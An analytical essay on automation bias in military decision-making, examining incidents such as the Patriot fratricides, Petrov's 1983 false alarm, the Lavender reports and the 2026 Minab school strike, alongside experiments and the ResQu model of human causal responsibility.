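The crew never received the information that would have identified the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

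The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the delay could have killed them if the symbol had been correct. The crew launched the missile themselves, in self-defence and within their rules of engagement. The board listed the rules, the firing doctrine and the training among eight groups of contributory factors. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

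A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Less information about this case is public. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, published only a summary of its classified report on Patriot. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that training had taught operators to trust the software.

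The board thought that this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, and Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about nine false alarms. About half of all alarms would be false, even though the software was right about more than 99.9 per cent of friendly flights. An operator who knew only that the software was very reliable would have far too much confidence in any one alarm.

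The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. According to Armed Forces Journal, an earlier Army Research Laboratory team had reached a similar view and blamed "undisciplined automation" for operators' poor grasp of the situation. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already decide whether to fire, so a button for approving each shot would not have been enough. They also needed a reason to doubt the symbol and a way to check it.

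### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov did doubt the system. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the system had given the warning its highest level of reliability.

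Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his account, he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the warning system was new, and ground-based radars had not confirmed a launch. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance. His strongest reason, that a real attack would be larger, came from his general knowledge of nuclear strategy and not from any display.

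Petrov's job was to report whether the warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. He had only minutes, since a missile from the United States would arrive in roughly half an hour and the leadership would need time to respond. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is uncertain. Soviet investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov said that the authorities first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

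Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. In the BBC interview, he said he had thought the odds were about even. His case shows that a person can reject a confident warning under severe pressure, but it is not good evidence that operators should generally trust their instincts. If the missiles had been real, his government would have lost much of its warning time because of the same decision.

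### Lavender, 2023–24

Large targeting organisations also act on software recommendations. Hundreds of people may contribute to one strike, and the officer who approves it may never meet the analysts who described the target. This makes it harder than in a small team to reconstruct what any one person saw.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 and had at one point marked as many as 37,000. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

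According to these officers, the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were there by mistake. Reviewers could have studied the underlying intelligence, but the officers said nobody required them to. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

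The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent with one another, but anonymous. The army has not published records of how long reviewers spent on each name and what they opened, which would do much to settle the disagreement.

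If the officers are right, the reviewers had only 20 seconds because of the number of names and the pace their commanders expected. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had little time because an aircraft was approaching.

### The Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles struck the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports these findings. It also cites a separate UN communication that counted at least 168 deaths but did not present that number as final. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh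 Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines in detail whether the strike was a war crime.

The mission's figures establish the harm, but most of what we know about the decision comes from anonymous officials. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and suggests targets, then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. The same sources said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

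Earlier reports had blamed people. In March, officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. These accounts could be reconciled if people left the old label in the database, Maven passed it on in a recommendation, and other people failed to check that recommendation. In that case, replacing Maven with a paper list might have led to the same strike, unless the slower work had given someone a chance to notice the school.

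There were many signs that the site was a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. The school also appeared in a local business listing, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the attack. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

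Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform itself contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, the software helped put the school on the target list but also gave people a reason to check it.

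The building at Minab was where the record placed it, and the reported mistake was about what it was used for. The error therefore probably had little to do with how accurately Maven identifies objects. Critics sometimes cite Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and Air Force Times mentions these figures in connection with Minab.

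AI can also introduce an error before anyone proposes a target. In September 2026, CNN reported on a false intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, about a Chinese ship. At Minab, by contrast, the error reportedly came from an outdated human record.

The public still does not know who approved the strike, what that person saw, or whether the alerts reached them. Retired General David Petraeus said on 23 October 2026 that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a human had made the final decision. This is plausible, since US doctrine gives commanders the decision to strike, but Petraeus did not claim to have seen the inquiry's findings.

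The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by that date. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general in charge submitted a draft in April and that Central Command then held it. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months.

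### Why dividing time by targets is misleading

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't measure how long people spent on each decision.

Much of the review happens before a campaign begins. Albergotti's sources said that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Many reviewers also work at the same time. If 50 of them divided 1,000 targets over eight hours, they would have an average of 24 minutes for each one.

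The average review time can also make the review look more thorough than it was, because it can hide targets that nobody checked. Reviewers might spend an hour on a command bunker next to a hospital, then approve a hundred familiar sites as a batch without opening any files. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war, so some targets may have had years of scrutiny and others very little.

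The 86 seconds is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum. The 20 seconds in the Lavender reports is contested, but it is better evidence because it comes from someone who described doing the reviews. For Minab, the useful figure would be how long anyone spent on the school's record after the building stopped being part of the base, which is not public.

### Which version each incident resembles

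In version 1 of the base-defence case, the facts ruled out the other options. In version 2 they seemed closed because evidence was hidden, and in version 3 the consequences of refusing ruled them out. In version 4, the leader did not look for other options. Real incidents don't fit these versions exactly, partly because each involved several people who did not all see the same things.

| Incident | Closest version | How sure one can be |
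|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 4 for the adviser, 2 for the captain | Fairly sure about the data, less sure why the crew misread them |
| Tornado | 2 | Fairly sure |
| F/A-18 | Probably 2 | Unsure, because the full report is classified |
| Petrov | 2, but he refused | Moderately sure, mainly on his own account |
| Lavender | 4, or 3 if superiors demanded the pace | Unsure, because the army disputes the reports |
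| Minab | 2, 3 or 4 | Unsure until the inquiry is public |

Crowe defended Rogers almost as if the Vincennes case were version 1, arguing that no other course was prudent given what the captain believed. But in version 1 all the evidence anyone had pointed to an attack, while the ship's own consoles showed an airliner climbing. Rogers was more like the leader in version 2, except that people kept the evidence from him by reporting the opposite of what their screens showed. Like the leader in version 4, the adviser did not look at the correct altitude in front of him, although he had far more to distract him.

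In the Tornado case, a missing radio link, unloaded codes and a broken transponder hid the aircraft's identity, though nobody had designed a filter to do so. The crew's training also pushed them towards firing, but no order required them to get a superior's consent to hold fire, so version 3 is a poor fit. Petrov's display was just as one-sided, but he refused to act on it because he knew something about nuclear attacks that the system did not take into account.

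Which version Minab fits depends on whom the alerts reached. If they reached only the staff who compiled the list, the officer who approved the strike was in the position described in version 2. If the officer could see the alerts but did not look, the case would fit version 4. If the first day's schedule left no way to hold back a target for re-verification without disobeying orders, version 3 would be the closest match, and the inquiry would need to examine whoever set the schedule.

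## How often do people reject a machine's recommendation?

Real incidents are a poor guide to how often people reject a machine's recommendation, because investigators mostly study cases that ended in disaster, not those where an operator rightly ignored a warning. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong and count how many people follow them.

### Why an agreement rate is not enough

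Suppose a system recommends one of two options 100 times and is right 90 times. Two operators each follow 90 of the recommendations.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 80 |

Operator A caught every mistake, while Operator B caught none and also rejected ten good recommendations. Both agreed with the system equally often, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show which operator did better, and a high rate isn't evidence for or against automation bias. To detect the bias, we need to measure separately how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

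Following even a wrong recommendation can be justified reliance rather than automation bias. Suppose a leader working alone would identify 70 of every 100 aircraft correctly, the system identifies 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 aircraft, and the system will be right about 27 of those and the leader about seven. A leader who cannot tell which seven those are will make the fewest mistakes by following the system every time, even though this means getting wrong the seven that the leader alone would have gotten right. Reliance becomes automation bias when the leader has evidence against a particular recommendation but doesn't look at that evidence or gives it too little weight.

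The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. If the leader in this example rejected the machine's advice on all 34 aircraft, the team would get 70 right instead of 90.

People can also agree with a machine without being influenced by it. An operator who already thinks an aircraft is hostile will approve a recommendation to engage it, whatever the system's reputation. In several of the experiments below, participants therefore answer once before they see the advice and again afterward.

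### Identifying aircraft

When Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision support in 2004, most survey research covered only pilots or other narrow groups, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants said whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, then heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

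Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the differences are modest, and the rates include changes for the better and for the worse.

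Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to check an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

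| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds (adjusted) | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The second row is the most useful because it leaves out rounds in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

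Kahn and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is, because the third row probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, the total would be about 519, close to the 516 reported. Kahn and colleagues treat the row as a measure of aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. That is doubtful, since about half the advice was right and cadets would have to have rejected right advice almost nine times in ten.

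The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better established, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to defer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. Military training may explain the rest, but the cadets also volunteered from a single course and took part in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the difference.

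They also measured only whether people followed bad advice, which is one half of automation bias. The other half is missing something the system failed to flag. Participants couldn't make that error because they could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

### Reversing a decision to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in two simulations of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

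The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The first simulation took place in a laboratory with a university sample, and the second took place online with a more varied group.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1 per cent | 65.0 per cent |
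| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3 per cent | 67.3 per cent |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8 per cent | 41.3 per cent |

Random advice could lower the online group's accuracy below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve, because a robot that disagrees regardless of the facts is wrong whenever the participant's first answer was right. An online participant who always gave way would have been right in only about 35 per cent of disagreements.

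Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants certainly overrated the robot. In the online simulation, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and they got no feedback on either during the task. If those ratings had been accurate, deferring to the robot would often have been sensible. The symbol had also disappeared, so participants had only a brief memory to check the robot's answer against. This is more like version 2 of the base-defence case, in which the leader could not check, than version 4, in which the leader did not bother to.

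The simulations had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people deferred *because* the adviser was a machine. The machine's appearance made little difference. In the online simulation, participants changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed text and 68 per cent with a talking humanoid. They were less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests they took the killing seriously even in a game.

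The contrast with West Point is smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, whereas the 8.3 per cent for cadets probably includes rounds in which the AI repeated a cadet's own mistake. But the gap is so wide that this difference in counting is unlikely to explain most of it. Another difference is that the cadets had the aircraft and a guide in front of them.

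### Soldiers who resisted or ignored the machine

Two experiments with military participants found no sign of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

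This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will always prefer a machine's recommendation to a human's, but weaker evidence that they reject the right recommendations. The study compares human and machine sources, and a person could approve too many strikes from both. Greater caution about the software is aversion in the strict sense only if the software deserved as much trust as the officers did. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

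The result is hard to reconcile with anonymous accounts that Israeli reviewers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. Participants who know researchers are watching may take more care than reviewers working through thousands of names. The accounts could also be wrong. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

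In an Australian experiment, machine-style labels made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated remote weapon in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The rules allowed officers to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, and others had none.

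Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision, but the object the stranger held often did. In one set of clips, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they tended to shoot people they should have spared.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The labels also named objects rather than recommending a shot, so a soldier could ignore them without rejecting any advice.

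For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems that varied in nine features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to think about them, but it did not test whether they would reject a bad recommendation from a system they trust.

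### Advice with no right answer

Some tactical recommendations involve a choice between values, and no later discovery will prove them right or wrong. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice in *Robots in the moral loop*. The advice came after 62 US military cadets had spent three months working through command exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

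The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. Each cadet made a first choice, received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

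The first piece of advice moved 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent). Advice from the robot moved 20 of 41 and advice from the human moved 10 of 21, which is almost the same proportion, but groups this small could hide a difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 30 who moved, 28 moved again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended up where they had started.

Because the dilemma has no correct answer, we cannot call these changes either automation bias or justified reliance. A cadet who had overlooked the total number of deaths might change an answer for a good reason. Some might also have changed their answers because someone asked them again, and the experiment had no group that answered three times without advice. Still, the second round suggests that the first recommendation had not firmly convinced most of the cadets who changed their answers after it. A team that hears only one recommendation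 would not get this chance to reconsider.

### What moves people between the two errors

People who are surer of their own judgment defer less. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory simulation, those who stood by their first answer had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who gave way. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right later changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical diagnosis, more experienced participants also relied less on AI advice. Deferring less does not guarantee better decisions, since a confident person can also be wrong.

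Training can make people more or less likely to reject a machine's recommendation. West Point teaches cadets about the limits of AI, and they were relatively good at resisting wrong advice. The army had trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system. A study that only compares trained with untrained people may therefore miss the important factor, which is what the training taught people to do when the system's recommendation conflicts with other evidence.

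In *Stuck on Suggestions*, average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants worked under time pressure. That is a fairly small increase from a small experiment, but it fits seven earlier studies, cited in *Offloading Score* (2026), in which time pressure made people depend more on outside tools.

Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on when they have time to think. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, reviews research and reports that people rely more on AI suggestions if they have had little time to assess the situation beforehand, and are less likely to follow the advice blindly if they have enough time afterwards. The leader in the base-defence case sees "warn" and "hold" marked unacceptable from the start, so the 20 seconds include no time to form an independent view first.

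West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Comparable members of the public did not respond to either description. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate, but a false assurance that a system is well tested would probably influence them more than it would the public.

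People made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera cited by Kahn and colleagues. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has had no practice at spotting a wrong one. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012) describes an older experiment in which a decision aid was right 80 per cent of the time. People were less accurate when the aid was wrong, but they also took longer, so some may have noticed a conflict without resolving it.

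People often use a system's advice better when they can see how the system reached it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a task in which participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission, either by accepting the system's recommended Plan A or by choosing Plan B. The recommendation was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants used the advice better when they had information about how the system made its calculations, but a statement of the system's confidence did not help.

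In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected the information to be most useful to people who received no recommendation, and those people did seem to study it more closely. The recommendation itself made decisions faster and more accurate, which is a reason not to solve automation bias by simply removing recommendations.

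A meta-analysis summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that transparency improved accuracy and made people depend more on automation. Both can be good if the system is usually right. But an explanation can only cover the data the software used. In version 2, a detailed account of why the aircraft looked hostile would still have left out the flight plan, and might have made the leader more willing to fire.

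### How far the results carry over to trained teams

Participants in these experiments mostly worked alone, and no lives were at stake. Members of a real crew have colleagues who may spot an error or, as on the Vincennes, repeat one. Stress, fatigue and fear could make operators defer more, while the prospect of killing someone could make them more careful. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat detection, and they call for tests with experienced personnel. The cadets and trainee officers are closer to the people who will use such systems, but they had not yet spent years working with one.

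The experiments also differ from field use in how often the adviser is wrong. In the aircraft and drone experiments, it was wrong about half the time, because researchers need many wrong recommendations to get a reliable count. A fielded system might be wrong once in several hundred cases. Multiplying the cadets' 8.3 per cent by the number of targets in a campaign would therefore not give a sound estimate of how many errors will get through.

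None of the experiments truly left participants with one acceptable option.

| Experiment | Choices open to participants | Evidence against wrong advice | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point, easy rounds | Friend or enemy | On the screen | 4 |
| Drone simulations | Enemy or ally, then fire or withdraw | In memory only | 2 |
| Australian clips | Shoot or hold fire | On the screen | 4 |
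| Ethical adviser | Five ways of dividing deaths | None, as no answer was correct | None |

The Australian experiment came closest in one respect, because the rules of engagement made only one decision correct in each clip. But participants had to find that decision themselves, and the labels did not rule out any options. The wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues removed options, but players could not override the restriction, so the game could not measure how often people reject a recommendation.

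The table has no test of version 3. Participants could reject the advice without having to break an order, explain themselves to a superior or leave a base undefended. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same wrong recommendation and the same evidence against it, but require only one group to get a superior's consent before refusing. The difference in rejection rates would show how much of the apparent deference to the machine was obedience to the rule.

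## How much of the outcome did the human contribute?

Rejection rates show how often people depart from a machine's recommendation, but not how much their judgment affects what the team does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring this effect as a person's causal responsibility, defined as the share of the team's actions that the machine's conclusions cannot account for. The score ranges from 0, when every action can be predicted from the machine's conclusions, to 1, when those conclusions do not help predict the actions at all.

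### Calculating the human share

The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability *p*, the entropy of whether it happens is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has none. If a system labels 20 per cent of contacts hostile, the entropy of its label is about 0.72 bits, which is less than for a coin toss because guessing "not hostile" would match the label 80 per cent of the time.

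Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing, on average, after we learn another. Let Y be the machine's classification and Z the action the team takes. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before we see the label, and H(Z|Y) is what remains afterwards. The human share is the ratio of the two:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Suppose the base-defence team deals with 1,000 contacts and the system labels 200 of them hostile. If the leader always follows the label, the label fully determines the action, so H(Z|Y) and the score are both 0. Now suppose the leader engages 90 per cent of the "hostile" contacts and 5 per cent of the others.

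| Label | Contacts | Engaged | Uncertainty left about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 180 | 0.469 bits |
| Other | 800 | 40 | 0.286 bits |

The team engages 220 of the 1,000 contacts, so H(Z) is the entropy of a 22 per cent chance, about 0.76 bits. H(Z|Y) is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of contacts: 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.32 bits. The score is 0.32 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.42.

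The score is as high as 0.42, even though this leader agrees with the system on 940 of the 1,000 contacts, because most of that agreement consists of not firing, which is easy to predict anyway. Of the 220 engagements, 40 were against contacts that the system had not labelled hostile.

Those 40 also show that, on this measure, a leader who can only stop the machine contributes less than one who can also start something else. Douer and Meyer assume that a person can engage a contact whatever its label. If the leader could only approve or refuse the system's proposals, and still refused one in ten, the score would drop to about 0.14.

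### What the model predicts

To estimate typical scores, Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon system that sorts targets from harmless objects with the help of an operator. Both the system and the operator can make mistakes, and sensitivity measures how well each tells targets from harmless objects. If the two kinds of object are equally common and both kinds of error are treated alike, a sensitivity of 1 means being right about 69 per cent of the time, and 2.3 means about 87 per cent.

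| Machine's sensitivity compared with the person's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the person and the machine use unrelated evidence, such as a visual image and a radar signature, and that the person knows exactly how good the machine is and combines the two sources in the best possible way. They also assume that neither improves or tires and that time pressure has no effect. The first assumption fails in version 2 of the base-defence case, where everything the leader knew came through the system, so the human share would be lower than the table suggests.

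The table also assumes that the person and the machine's designers value errors in the same way. When they don't, the human share can rise even if the machine is a much better judge. A designer who is very worried about missing an attack will build a system that flags many aircraft the leader would spare, so a sensible leader relies on it less. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the human share was below 0.1 when their thresholds were similar, but between 0.4 and 0.5 when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. That is a much bigger disagreement than one between thresholds of 60 and 80 per cent for "hostile", which differ by a factor of less than three when expressed as odds.

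Douer and Meyer found that the person contributed the same share of the outcome whether in the loop or on it. This is because their model leaves out time, and the person has the same information and the last word in both arrangements. But a leader who is still undecided after 20 seconds prevents the shot when in the loop and permits it when on the loop. By contrast, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a classification of the ways people take part in AI systems, draws a related distinction. It treats a person's presence in the chain of decision as structurally different from oversight of the system, although European legal writing often equates the two.

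Douer and Meyer conclude from these results that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as machines improve, designers will have to either let them act alone or limit their use, because a compromise between the two may keep people in place only to satisfy a regulation. The model supports "misleading" better than "futile", because it shows that a person's presence does not guarantee much influence. Whether a small influence is worth having depends on what the person prevents, which the score does not measure.

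### A control room where the machine dictated the action

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors report when any of 30 milk containers is empty, and an operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that container ruins milk worth about 5,000 shekels. To check an alert, the operator must climb a ladder and look inside, and if the alert was true, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

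About one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Because false alerts are so rare, a container that triggers an alert is empty in 99.8 per cent of cases even when the operator believes it still holds milk. Flushing the container in those cases costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while checking it costs about 748 shekels in lost time. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert. Under that policy, the alert fully determines the operator's action, and the human share is 0.

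The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator they interviewed assigned the operator in the incident little responsibility for the loss, while the shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and production worker held that operator largely or wholly responsible. In another incident, the operator went to check an alert that proved correct, and the delay cost 750 shekels. The supervisor, finance chief and production worker held the operator responsible for that loss too. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and they interviewed only one person in each job.

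They regard the harsher judgments as mistaken, since the operator's objective share was 0. But the critics had a reasonable point, because the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier and would have known that the alert was suspicious, as a full container lasts about four hours. Given the factory's costs, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the container holds milk exceeds about 13 per cent, and a clear memory of having just filled it might well put the chance above that. The 90 per cent figure is an average over such memories and much vaguer ones, so always obeying is the best policy on average but not for every alert. We therefore can't tell from the score of 0 whether the operator should have called the supervisor that morning.

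### Predicted, measured and felt shares

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with behaviour, because people do not always use machines in the best possible way. Sixty students played quality inspectors. On each trial, the student judged from a rectangle's height whether an item was defective, and a red or green square showed the system's classification. Students lost twice as many points for missing a defect as for rejecting a good item. For half of the students, the heights of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student worked with both a weak and a strong system.

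In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two strong systems. One weighed errors as the students did. The other was overcautious, flagging 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of good ones.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
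| Strong | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

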